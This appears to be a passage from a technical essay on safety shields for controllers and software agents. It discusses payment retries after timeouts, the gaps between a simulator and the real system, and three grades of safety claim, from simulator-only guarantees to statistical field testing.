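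A payment shows why the list has to be complete. If an agent sends a payment and the call times out, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through before the connection broke. The agent receives the same message either way. If the model contains only the first outcome, the shield permits a second attempt, and the customer may pay twice. If it contains both, the shield forbids a second attempt until the agent has checked whether the payment arrived. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues gives full marks to an agent that repeats the correct call after an error, which is sensible for a weather lookup but wrong for a payment. Some calls never return. Zhou and colleagues cite a widely used agent framework that by default sets no time limit for a reply, so a model in which every action leads to a next state does not describe it.

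Software has a large advantage over machines because an engineer can often use a copy of the real program as the simulator, which removes much of the model error for that program. The remaining differences between the simulator and the real system come from other companies' services, which may change without notice, and from people. An attacker can search for the one input that the model handles wrongly, so a failure rate measured on randomly chosen inputs is a poor measure of security.

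### Three ways to report a shield

The wording of a safety claim should show which evidence supports it. The weakest claim concerns only the simulator:

> *In simulator S, with the stated version and settings, every controller that obeys this shield stays safe at every decision, from any starting state in the winning region.*

A guarantee that the shield keeps the simulator safe requires a game that contains every move the simulator can make, such as one computed by a reachability tool. A shield computed from sample points does not meet this requirement, however dense the points are. For such a shield, the claim has to be statistical and give the number and length of the simulated runs, as for the ball strategy trained under Coshy's shield. If the world model is learned, the claim should name the model and the data it was learned from instead of the simulator.

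A stronger claim covers a whole family of plants:

> *This shield keeps every plant safe whose next state, after any permitted action in the winning region, lies within ε of a state that simulator S can return.*

To support this claim, the engineer has to solve the game with the margin and the allowances for missed samples and sensor errors included, and show that the winning region is not empty. The claim is then true even if no such plant exists. To apply it to a particular machine, the engineer needs measurements that support the bound for the states and actions the shield permits. The engineer should report the bound's confidence level, how often the bound may fail, and the conditions of the measurements. A learned world model also requires a limit on how often the model classifies an unsafe state as safe. Goodall and Belardinelli assume a bound on their model's error but do not establish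 one for their experiments, so their results do not support a claim of this kind.

The strongest claim about an actual machine comes from testing it:

> *In 300 runs of 120 seconds on machine M, with controller K and randomly drawn starting states, no violation occurred. With 95% confidence, the probability of a violation is below 1% per run under the tested conditions.*

Estimating a failure rate requires independent runs, a number of runs fixed in advance, and a record of every failure. The estimate doesn't require a bound on the gap between the world model and the real system, but it covers only one controller and one set of conditions.

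If a car has driven a million miles without intervention, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the rate is probably below one per million miles, but a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of such a record. They also point out that the rate may change after the test, because other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. The claim should therefore include the date and traffic conditions of the test as well as the number of miles.
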